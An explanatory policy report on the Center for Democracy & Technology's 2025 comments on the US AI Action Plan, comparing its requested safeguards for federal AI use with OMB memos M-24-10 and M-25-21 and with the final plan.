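# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology's 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan

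## What was the government asking, and what rules were in force when CDT answered?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that says it works "to advance civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age" (CDT, 2025). Its 15-page submission to the White House, dated 14 March 2025, addressed what a coming national AI plan should contain. CDT argued that American leadership in AI depends on public trust and that trust depends on safeguards, above all where the government itself uses AI. The administration published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025.

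When CDT wrote its comments, the White House was collecting ideas for the plan, and its budget office was rewriting the binding rules on how federal agencies may use AI. Both efforts came from the same presidential order.

### The order and the request for comments

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The stated goals are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not define dominance, and its policy sentence does not mention rights or trust.

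Trump gave the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto and the national security adviser 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new dominance policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memos bind federal agencies, had 60 days, until 24 March, to revise its memos on agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) and purchase of AI (M-24-18) "as necessary" to fit that policy.

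The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) called for public comments on 6 February through NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. In the Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025), OSTP asked which priority actions would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. It partly answered its own question by stating in the notice that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate". In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Lynne Parker, OSTP's principal deputy director, likewise called the plan "the first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance".

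OSTP listed some twenty topics, ranging from chips, data centers and energy to export controls, and including government use of AI, risks, data privacy, procurement and safety standards. The list did not include civil rights or discrimination, but OSTP welcomed comments on any relevant AI policy topic. Each respondent could send one document of at most 15 pages by 11:59 p.m. on 15 March. OSTP encouraged concrete proposals but promised only to consider them.

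CDT used its full page allowance and filed a day early. NITRD's page of comments on the request holds 10,068 submissions, excluding duplicates and off-topic ones. The comment window closed nine days before OMB's own deadline, so a group that cared about government use of AI had reason to write to both offices.

### The 2020 order and the inventories

Governmentwide rules on federal agencies' own use of AI go back to Trump's first term. He signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020), on the premise that adoption of AI "will depend significantly on public trust". Under the order's nine principles, agencies' AI had to be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable, and its benefits had to significantly outweigh its risks.

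The order set out these principles but no procedures for applying them. Each agency could decide what counted as "sufficiently understandable", and Trump left the detailed guidance to OMB. The order was more concrete about the use case inventory, a yearly list of each agency's current and planned uses of AI, excluding classified and sensitive ones. Agencies had to publish these lists as far as practicable. They also had to check existing systems against the order, then draw up plans to fix or retire those that fell short. The order did not apply to the Defense Department, agencies wholly within the intelligence community, AI research, or AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors.

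GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the early inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete entries. Most of the listed uses were still in planning, and agencies reported about 200 in operation.

Congress put the inventories into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. Under the Act's inventory section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, OMB must require every agency except the Defense Department to keep and publish an inventory for five years, into early 2028. But Congress let OMB's director decide how the inventories are published and specified very little about what each entry must contain, so a later OMB could require less detail in them without breaking the law.

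### What M-24-10 required

OMB supplied the missing procedures in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the memo known as M-24-10, which it issued on 28 March 2024. Every agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days, and the large ones had to set up a governance board led by their deputy secretary. Most of the memo's force came from its section on risk, which set specific duties for two classes of AI.

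An agency began by asking whether the output of an AI system served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. If it did, the next question was what the decision affected. The AI was rights-impacting if the decision concerned a specific person or entity and had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of three things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, credit or employment
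- access to critical government services, such as healthcare or public housing

The safety-impacting class covered AI that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. For this class, it was also enough for the AI's output to directly produce an action, such as steering a vehicle. A system could belong to both classes.

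For each class, OMB listed fourteen groups of uses in an appendix and presumed that they qualified. The rights list included facial recognition by law enforcement, crime forecasting, risk scores in immigration cases, hiring and firing, and decisions on eligibility for benefits. Medical diagnosis was on both lists. A Chief AI Officer could remove a listed use from its class, but only after a documented risk assessment of that system in its context. The officer had to make this decision personally and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary with its reasons.

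For AI in either class, OMB set nine minimum practices, the first three of which an agency had to finish before using the system:

1. Write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, its expected benefit, its risks and the quality of its data. Where the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.
2. Test the system under conditions as close as possible to real use. An agency without access to a vendor's code or model had to find another way, such as querying the service and studying its outputs.
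3. Get a review of the assessment and the test results from an office that had no direct part in developing the system.
4. Monitor the system for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety.
5. Repeat the risk review at least once a year, and after any significant modification, with fresh testing.
6. Mitigate new risks, and stop using the AI if they stay above an acceptable level.
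7. Train the operators, including against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence.
8. Identify the decisions that the AI may not take without additional human oversight.
9. Describe the system in plain language in the public inventory, and tell people who deal with a service that relies on it.

Agencies had to meet six more requirements for rights-impacting AI. Before using a system, an agency had to test whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups than for others, and check whether seemingly innocuous data could act as a proxy for race, age or another protected trait. It had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the AI for decisions if it could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination. It also had to consult affected communities, through hearings, usability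 tests or public calls for comment, and use their feedback. Once the system was running, the agency had to keep monitoring it for discrimination.

The remaining three practices protected individuals affected by an agency's use of AI. The agency had to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. It had to offer timely human consideration to anyone who wanted to contest the outcome. It also had to let people opt out in favor of a human alternative, except where the AI served only to fight fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or conduct a criminal investigation. Qualifiers such as "where practicable" limited the last two requirements, so neither was an unconditional right.

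Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, though OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a particular use. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a requirement for a particular system if the officer found in writing that following it would increase overall risk or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, and the officer who judged it was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Officers had to report each waiver to OMB, and agencies had to publish summaries.

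Intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices, though OMB encouraged them in a footnote to follow the practices anyway. The memo did not cover AI that formed part of a national security system. The practices applied to the Defense Department's other AI, but the department did not have to list its uses individually and had to publish only aggregate figures.

### How far agencies had got

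The OMB memo M-24-10 was still in force when CDT wrote. Trump had revoked the Biden order behind it, but OMB did not rescind the memo until 3 April 2025, when it issued a replacement, M-25-21. It is less clear how well agencies complied. The trade news site FedScoop, in *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*, counted 1,757 publicly disclosed uses at 37 agencies in December 2024, up from 710 a year earlier. Agencies had labeled 227 of them rights- or safety-impacting, including 145 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses, 351 of them rights- or safety-impacting.

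Clare Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the riskier uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out. She added that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases". The AI auditing firm BABL AI, in *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, put the number at 206. If those were among the 227 riskier uses counted in December, about nine in ten had an extension; if they were among the 351 counted in January, nearly six in ten did. These figures are compatible with Martorana's percentages, since a system could have a completed impact assessment and still need more time for another practice. But in March 2025 agencies still had an extra year to meet many of the safeguards, and had yet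 to show that they could meet them in full.

### CDT and the letters of 6 March

CDT knew the memo well. Commenting on the draft in December 2023, CDT (2023) called its minimum practices "essential" and asked OMB to make the waiver process stricter and more open. It also wanted the list of presumed rights-impacting uses to cover the surveillance of public housing tenants and AI aimed at union organizing. The final list includes the monitoring of public housing tenants. It does not mention unions. (Other groups commented too, so the first change was not necessarily CDT's doing.)

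On 6 March 2025, less than three weeks before OMB's revision was due, two coalitions wrote to OMB director Russell Vought and asked specifically for M-24-10's protections. CDT signed one of the letters.

The letter CDT signed came from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. FAS (2025) and sixteen other signatories urged OMB to uphold M-24-10 so that agencies would keep their inventories "at their current level of detail". They tailored their case to the new administration, saying that inventories began under Trump, help the public see how agencies spend tax money, and show vendors what the government might buy. The letter also went to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It contains no request to keep the minimum practices.

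The American Civil Liberties Union led the broader appeal, in which it and twelve co-signers asked OMB to keep both the inventories and the minimum practices, including real-world testing, independent review and the duty to stop using harmful AI (ACLU, 2025). They argued that federal law already mandates these provisions, which overstates what the statutes they cite require. Congress did require inventories, and in the AI in Government Act of 2020 it told OMB to issue guidance on best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Neither passage they quote includes an opt-out or a notice of adverse decisions. Their appeal to Trump's own record was better supported, because the 2020 order does require benefits to significantly outweigh risks.

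CDT did not sign the ACLU letter, and its submission to OSTP eight days later did not explain why. Five organizations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, signed both letters, so signing one did not rule out signing the other. Opposition to the minimum practices is an unlikely explanation, given what CDT had written in 2023. Several requests in its OSTP submission resemble those practices, but CDT based them on Trump's 2020 order and never mentioned M-24-10.

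## What safeguards did CDT ask for when the government itself uses AI?

CDT mostly presented its safeguards as a way to win the AI race. It sometimes described protecting people's rights as a good in itself, but more often as necessary to get Americans to use AI.

### From trust to leadership

Put in order, the argument that CDT made in its introduction and conclusion runs like this:

1. American leadership in AI depends on investment and innovation, and wide adoption fuels both.
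2. People, businesses and agencies adopt AI when they trust it.
3. They trust it only if it works, suits its purpose and protects their rights and safety.
4. The Action Plan should therefore include steps that bring government and private AI up to that standard.

The last step depends on CDT's unstated assumption that safeguards improve AI systems enough for people to notice and trust them more.

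CDT drew its premises from Trump's own executive orders. In the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), he declared that the country "must foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" and protect civil liberties and privacy to realize the technology's full potential. He also made it policy to "sustain and enhance" American leadership in AI, and his 2025 order repeated that phrase with "dominance" in place of leadership. CDT took a list of principles from Executive Order 13960, his 2020 order on agencies' own use of AI.

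The third document was OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), or M-21-06, a memo that Trump had ordered in 2019. Russell Vought, who was OMB director again when CDT wrote its comments, signed it. He repeated the premise that adoption depends on public trust, and told agencies to consider discrimination, disclosure and public participation when they regulate AI. CDT summarized those parts accurately but left out his warning against a "precautionary approach" that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard", and his advice that agencies should sometimes refrain from regulating.

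A bigger difficulty with using M-21-06 here is that OMB expressly excluded the government's own use of AI from the memo. CDT did not misquote it, since CDT acknowledged that the memo was about the private sector. But the memo supports the general claim about trust and very little of what CDT wanted from federal agencies.

M-24-10 was a more obvious source for these safeguards. In comments on federal AI purchasing, CDT (2024) had cited the memo and treated its minimum practices as the baseline. In 2025, CDT instead argued that Trump's first-term principles had since won support from both parties in Congress, the standards agency NIST and large companies. That case was probably easier to make to this White House, but it meant relying on orders that contain mostly principles instead of a memo full of definitions and deadlines.

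### Do safeguards speed adoption?

CDT cited one figure on adoption, the 2,133 AI uses that federal agencies reported for 2024, about three times as many as a year earlier. OMB issued M-24-10 in 2024, so the memo evidently did not stop agencies from finding uses for AI. But the figure cannot show that safeguards helped, because agencies had until December to comply and some of the increase may reflect fuller reporting.

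The rest of CDT's evidence consists of state and local failures. It cited an Arkansas algorithm for allocating home care, a New York City chatbot for business owners, and a Los Angeles schools chatbot that, according to a whistleblower, misused student data.

In 2016, Arkansas began using its algorithm to decide how many hours of help with tasks such as bathing and dressing to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgment. Of the recipients assessed by May 2016, 47% lost hours and 43% gained them, according to a count by the advocacy group Legal Aid of Arkansas reported in *Judge: End care-hours setup* (Davis, 2018). The vendor's mistakes in accounting for diabetes and cerebral palsy lowered the hours of hundreds of people, and lawyers discovered these mistakes only after they sued, according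 to the investigative news site The Markup (2020).

The later court rulings support CDT's argument more than the errors do, because they show that a missing safeguard led to an automated system being stopped. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the state had not given the public adequate notice of it. The judge also blocked the state's attempt to bring it back with an emergency rule. Davis reported that officials then said they had no approved way to award hours and could not enroll anyone new. Legal Aid's lawyer replied that nurses could go back to using their judgment. CDT did not mention these events, and the article it cited was from two months before the May ruling.

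New York's chatbot is weaker support. The city launched it in 2023, and the next year reporters found that it wrongly told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also got the rules on housing vouchers wrong. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) recounts that the city added disclaimers and kept the chatbot online for almost two more years. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who put the cost at around half a million dollars, called it "functionally unusable", and the city took it down by 4 February 2026. Better testing before launch would probably have caught the errors, since reporters found them by asking ordinary questions, but the city did not drop the chatbot quickly even after it had failed very publicly.

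These cases show that failures can be expensive and, in Arkansas, dangerous for people who depended on the care. CDT did not compare agencies that had safeguards with agencies that lacked them, which it would have needed to do to show that safeguards speed adoption.

Surveys also cast doubt on the second premise, at least as a strict rule. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 66% of people across 47 countries regularly use AI on purpose, while only 46% are willing to trust it. Trust had fallen and use had risen since an earlier survey of 17 countries, conducted before ChatGPT's release, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Trust may still encourage use, since 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI and 80% use it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced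 economies. But AI could also offer people in emerging economies more, which would raise both trust and use.

Government use is different because the people affected by the AI don't decide whether to adopt it. Someone who receives a disability benefit cannot switch to an agency with better software. Public distrust slows an agency down only when it leads to action through the courts, legislation, budgets or elections.

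The British experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) comes closest to CDT's claim. Participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions, run either by humans or with AI. Some descriptions stressed efficiency. Others stressed that people could not understand the AI's decisions, challenge them, or easily reverse the government's reliance on it. Stressing efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control, while stressing the risks sharply lowered both.

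This supports CDT's position on appeals and explanations, but the participants read about missing safeguards, so the results don't show how much trust an agency gains by adding them. An agency could also take the results as advice to advertise its efficiency and keep quiet about the risks. Wuttke and colleagues warn that early gains of this kind can hide later damage, a pattern they call "failure by success".

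Announcing good principles seems to do little by itself to build trust. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust. Their existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI predicted it better. The review also covers a Portuguese survey that identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important elements in building trust. Perhaps people want safeguards but don't trust an agency more when it says it has them.

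CDT's argument that government mistakes with AI slow its adoption is plausible but unproven. However, several of CDT's requests do not depend on that argument. The risk of an agency wrongly cutting someone's benefits is a good reason for an appeal process, whether or not such mistakes slow adoption.

### The six practices, applied to one benefit cut

CDT set out six practices for federal agencies in about two pages, with few definitions and no deadlines. CDT and eight other groups had been much more demanding when OMB was drafting M-24-10. In *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*, they wanted agencies to justify using AI over non-AI alternatives and OMB to prohibit waivers of some key practices.

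An invented case illustrates what the shorter list would involve. Ruth receives $1,400 a month in disability benefits from a federal agency because of severe depression. The agency buys an AI system that reads case files and recommends which payments to reduce. Ruth's depression gets worse, and she stops going to appointments. The system recommends cutting her payment to $900 because her file shows no hospital visits for a year, and a caseworker approves the cut.

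The first practice is risk assessment, which the agency would do before using the system on real files. CDT wanted stronger protections for high-risk uses, including those that significantly affect a person's privacy, safety, liberty or legal rights, so that agencies would not spend the same effort on a tool that copy-edits reports. Ruth's case is easy, but it is harder to say what an agency should do about software that only decides which files a caseworker reads first. A year earlier, CDT had proposed an impact assessment for any automated system used to "make or influence" a decision that affects service delivery. That test would cover the sorting software and is broader than M-24-10's "principal basis" test. The 2025 submission contains no equivalent test.

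CDT also asked for testing before launch and during use, including tests for bias against legally protected groups. Suppose the agency runs the system on old cases in which doctors had confirmed that the person still qualified for full payment, and it wrongly recommends a cut in 5.6% of them. The error rate is 4% for people with physical disabilities but 12% for people with psychiatric disabilities, who make up a fifth of the cases. That gap gives the agency a reason to check how the system treats missing hospital visits. In 2024 CDT had asked for this kind of breakdown, by factors such as race, gender and disability. It also wanted vendors to hand over the individual test results, since some errors do more harm than others.

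Someone then has to decide whether a 12% error rate is acceptable. CDT's third practice was centralized governance. It asked the administration to keep and expand the Chief AI Officers, their interagency council and the agencies' AI governance boards. With this request, CDT was defending part of M-24-10. At Ruth's agency, the officer could delay the launch, and the board could hear from both the benefits office and the civil rights staff. The council could alert other agencies that had bought the same product. CDT did not say who should have the power to shut a system down.

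For the fourth practice, privacy and security, CDT mostly asked agencies to follow existing rules. AI can leak sensitive information, and new flows of data give attackers more ways in. Agencies must already publish a privacy impact assessment, a plain-language account of how they handle personal information, when they build or buy technology that collects it. For Ruth, the important question is what happens to her psychiatric records after the vendor's system reads them. CDT also wanted agencies to guard against new risks that existing rules may miss, but did not list specific protections.

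Public engagement might have prevented Ruth's problem. CDT suggested public hearings, formal comment periods and direct consultation with affected groups while agencies design, develop and use AI. A mental health organization could have told the agency that a patient who disappears from the records may be getting worse, which the developers might not learn from the files. But CDT did not ask for a duty to respond, so an agency could hold a hearing and ignore what it heard.

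The last practice is transparency. CDT wanted agencies to build on their public inventories, which would let Ruth find out that the system exists, but not that it was involved in her $500 cut. To learn that, she would need the notice that CDT requested, along with appeal, when AI affects individuals in high-risk settings. If the notice states only that her payment has changed, Ruth has to guess what to dispute. It would have to mention the year without hospital visits for her to know to send a letter from her doctor.

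CDT asked for notice and appeal but did not specify what a notice should contain or whether a human must decide the appeal. It also did not request M-24-10's right to opt out in favor of a human. Notice and appeal still go beyond Executive Order 13960, the order CDT relied on most. In that order, Trump told agencies to disclose relevant information to Congress, the public and other "appropriate stakeholders", but he gave individuals no right to notice or appeal. For these safeguards, CDT pointed to a bipartisan House task force that had recommended both.

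Agencies do not always respect the right to appeal. The Constitution's due process clause already lets people facing benefit cuts keep their benefits while they appeal, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). Three Arkansans used this right in a later dispute over home care, but the state cut their care anyway and left them without help for several months.

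### People accused of crimes

In criminal cases, CDT also asked the government to tell the accused person when an AI system generates evidence, or a lead that contributes to the accusation. It wanted the Justice Department to accept this disclosure as part of due process.

CDT's request is much stronger because it covers investigative leads. Suppose facial recognition software picks out a suspect and a witness then identifies the same person. Prosecutors may present only the witness in court, and the defense may never learn that a possibly mistaken match started the investigation. The request conflicts with an exception in Executive Order 13960 that protects sensitive law enforcement information from disclosure. CDT did not discuss how to reconcile the two.

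### DOGE

CDT wanted agencies to apply the six practices to AI they were already using, "most significantly" in the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. It cited February 2025 reports by the Washington Post that DOGE was feeding sensitive federal data into AI to find cuts, and by Wired that DOGE was working on software to automate the firing of government workers.

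CDT expressed "deep alarm" and asked the administration to explain how DOGE was using AI and what guardrails it had. It suggested publishing this information in the Action Plan, on DOGE's website and in the AI inventories. It also complained that the public lacked basic information about how DOGE protected the personal data it could access.

This is the sharpest language in the submission, but the request is modest, since CDT did not ask DOGE to stop using AI while it answered. The yearly inventories would also be slow to help, because an employee could lose a job long before the relevant entry appeared.

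### National security

Trump's 2020 order was less useful for military and intelligence AI, which it excludes. CDT argued that safeguards are especially important there because many uses put someone's life or liberty at stake, and because the secrecy that protects legitimate operations can also hide abuse. It made four main requests:

- Agencies should have to review key documents for declassification, including AI inventories, impact assessments and the legal memos that control how they use AI.
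- They should report regularly to the relevant committees of Congress.
- Senior officials should approve purchases of AI systems and uses that carry particularly high risks, with appropriate consultation of legal, civil rights and privacy staff.
- An independent body within the executive branch should oversee these uses, with the expertise and the power to see classified information.

A declassification review makes an agency consider whether it could release part of a document, though the reviewers can still decide to keep all of it secret. The legal memos may be the most revealing, because they would show what the government believes the law allows it to do with AI.

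CDT wanted the Chief AI Officers to coordinate across the 18 parts of the intelligence community. Like senior approval, they are an internal check, run by people who work for the agencies they are checking, so CDT also wanted an independent body. It had already urged Congress to create one. An earlier joint list from CDT and its allies had included an outside check on agencies' AI modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an existing federal watchdog.

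In 2025 CDT asked the administration to support an oversight body but did not say who would appoint its members or whether the president could fire them. It also did not ask for the body to have the power to halt a program. The overseers could use their access to classified files to find an abuse, but they would depend on the agency, the president or Congress to end it.

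## Which of those safeguards survived, on paper and in practice?

OMB decided on most of CDT's requests before the Action Plan appeared. On 3 April 2025, twenty days after CDT filed its comments, Russell Vought replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The Plan, released in July, added very little to the memo's safeguards.

### What OMB kept and what it dropped

In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into a single category, high-impact AI. A system still qualifies if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for these systems: testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route to human review and appeal, and a way for users and the public to give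 feedback.

The table compares CDT's six practices with the memo and with the recommendations in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

| CDT's request | M-25-21, April 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Impact assessment before deployment, with a reviewer from outside the development team | No such duty |
| Testing, including for bias | Testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards; no explicit comparison of demographic groups | Guidelines from NIST to help agencies evaluate their own systems; nothing on bias against protected groups |
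| Centralized governance | Chief AI Officers, agency boards and the interagency council | The council as the main venue for coordinating adoption |
| Privacy and security | Privacy and cybersecurity staff on agency boards; privacy effects in the impact assessment | Purchasing tools that comply with privacy law; security standards and plans for AI incidents |
| Public engagement | An option to submit feedback "where appropriate"; hearings only as a suggestion | Nothing on agencies' own uses |
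| Transparency, notice and appeal | Yearly inventories, published waivers, and human review and appeal "when appropriate"; no individual notice | A catalog of uses for other agencies; no notice or appeal |

The impact assessment survived nearly intact. An agency must describe the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment. But OMB dropped the rule against using AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks. Agencies must now stop using a system if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but a system that does very little good can pass that test if its risks are mitigated.

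OMB also dropped the explicit duty to test whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. Agencies still have to describe any data on protected classes, where applicable, and plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination. Their monitoring should detect possible violations of civil rights law. An agency could do all of this while measuring only an overall error rate, which would hide a gap like the one between people with physical and psychiatric disabilities in Ruth's invented case.

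Ruth would also no longer have to be told that AI was involved. She should still get a human review and a chance to appeal, because OMB presumes that the kind of system that recommended cutting her benefits is high-impact. The right to opt out in favor of a human is gone too, though people should be able to opt out of pilot programs "when possible". OMB states in a footnote that the memo creates no rights for the public, so she could not sue over a breach of the memo alone.

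One change favored CDT's position. In a companion memo on purchasing, OMB prohibited vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial models unless the agency explicitly agrees. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Biden-era version had no such ban. The ban partly settles what a vendor may do with someone's psychiatric records.

### Who can exempt a system

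OMB presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact, again including benefit eligibility and federal hiring. FedScoop noted that the examples no longer include election integrity or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent.

Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not belong in its class, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB. Now "an appropriate agency official" can decide this and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer may overrule the decision at any time but has to send it to OMB only on request. OMB also wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept AI risks, preferably those accountable for the AI's intended results. A program manager who wants a tool could therefore decide that the safeguards do not apply to it.

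A waiver still needs the Chief AI Officer's written approval and a report to OMB, and the officer must recertify it every year. An agency can avoid a safeguard more easily by deciding that the system is not high-impact. The main check on both routes is that agencies must publish a summary of each determination and waiver with its justification.

Most of these disputes are about the meaning of "principal basis". OMB says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a caseworker's signature is not enough to exempt a system. But on 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic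 before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a CDT policy analyst, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. Software that summarizes and recommends candidates will probably influence who gets the job, even if an official makes the final choice. Officials who thought the software too risky without safeguards could still apply them voluntarily, but OPM wrote its memo to reassure agencies it considered "overly cautious".

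Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, suggested a simpler test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*: whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That is close to the "make or influence" test CDT proposed in 2024. Her test would cover many more harmless tools, and agencies would need to scale the safeguards to the risk.

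### The Action Plan

The Plan's section on government is almost entirely about adoption. The administration credited OMB with "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration" and recommended building on that. It wanted to formalize the Chief AI Officer Council, which CDT had asked it to keep, and connect the council with other interagency bodies, including the Federal Privacy Council.

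The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, would run a procurement "toolbox" that would let any agency choose among several AI models. Agencies would also see a catalog of one another's AI uses, based on the inventories. This gives officials a reason besides public accountability to keep the inventories going. Other items would lend AI specialists between agencies, transfer successful tools, and start pilots at agencies that deal heavily with the public. As far as practicable, agencies would have to provide frontier language models and training to all employees whose work could benefit from the models.

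The phrase "civil rights" does not appear in the Plan's three pillars of recommendations. Civil liberties come up once, in a passage about scientific datasets. No recommendation would give people notice of an AI-assisted decision or a way to appeal it. On criminal justice, the administration was concerned about deepfakes being used as false evidence and wanted the Justice Department to help courts and agencies detect them. The Plan does not address CDT's request that the accused be told when AI produced evidence or a lead against them.

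The administration did accept something close to CDT's premise about trust. It attributed slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare partly to "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" and to unclear standards for governance and risk. Its remedies were national standards, places to test AI under regulators' supervision, and a "try-first" culture, whereas CDT would have put the safeguards first.

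On defense and intelligence, CDT's comments and the Action Plan overlap only on reliability. The administration wanted a virtual proving ground for military AI, updates to the Defense Department's responsible-AI frameworks, and an intelligence community standard on AI assurance. It also proposed research on interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, because unpredictable systems are hard to use "where lives are at stake". These measures could prevent some of the harms that worried CDT.

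The Plan includes none of CDT's four requests about who can see and stop a harmful use of AI: declassification reviews, regular reports to Congress on AI use, senior approval for the riskiest systems, and an independent oversight body. Instead, the Defense Department would list priority workflows for automation and, once each is automated, move it permanently to AI as soon as practicable. M-25-21 does not provide these safeguards either. Like M-24-10, it exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and excludes AI in national security systems.

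### Continuity or retreat?

An analysis by Brookings, a Washington think tank, has "continuity" in its title. Anex-Ries has made a similar case, telling FedScoop that the Trump administration retained "a significant number" of the earlier practices. He took this as a sign of broad support for guardrails. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, by contrast saw a retreat. *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, its response by Wildgen, argues that the government should set the standard for companies because it buys so much AI.

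When the administration revised the memo, Vought promised "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". Three months later, the Plan described the same revision as a cut in onerous rules.

Agencies' internal duties are largely unchanged, and they still have to test, assess, monitor and document. The safeguards were weakened mostly in what people outside the agency can learn or demand, and in the attention to unequal results. FAS also pointed to the discretion that agencies gained, which makes consistent implementation harder even where the requirements look alike.

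The inventories show some effect of that discretion. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses in the consolidated 2025 list, nearly 70% more than the final 2024 total. Agencies classed about 12% as high-impact, down from the roughly 16% they had called rights- or safety-impacting a year before. Part of the fall came from NASA, which listed 425 uses, up from 18, after it began including research projects. Without NASA, the high-impact share would be about 14%.

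Agencies also put 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not". Counting these would have raised the high-impact share to about 15%. Some of them surely are not high-impact, and officers could also remove uses under M-24-10. The number of high-impact uses still rose from 351 to roughly 430, so agencies have not simply emptied the category by reclassifying uses.

### After the April 2026 deadline

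Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the seven practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, did comparatively well. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.

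A completed inventory field is only the agency's own statement. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review. The State Department listed no established appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. Friedler found that Veterans Affairs explained its protections for veterans in less detail in its 2025 inventory than it had in 2024.

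Some agencies complied by reclassifying AI uses so that they no longer counted as high-impact. The Energy Department did this with its only two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That may well be right, since an office assistant is not obviously the basis for any decision about a person. The Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified a records system, and the agency's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

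Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use at the Energy Department, for a document search tool that the department did not even consider high-impact. Waivers may have been rare because reclassifying a system is easier than getting one, or because most agencies could meet the requirements.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop. Anex-Ries had little sympathy for agencies that were late, because they had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

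Public engagement seems to be the weakest practice. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* says that the public is generally not consulted in reality, and it describes typical inventory entries as a sentence long. Entries that short make it hard for people to learn about a system and comment on it.

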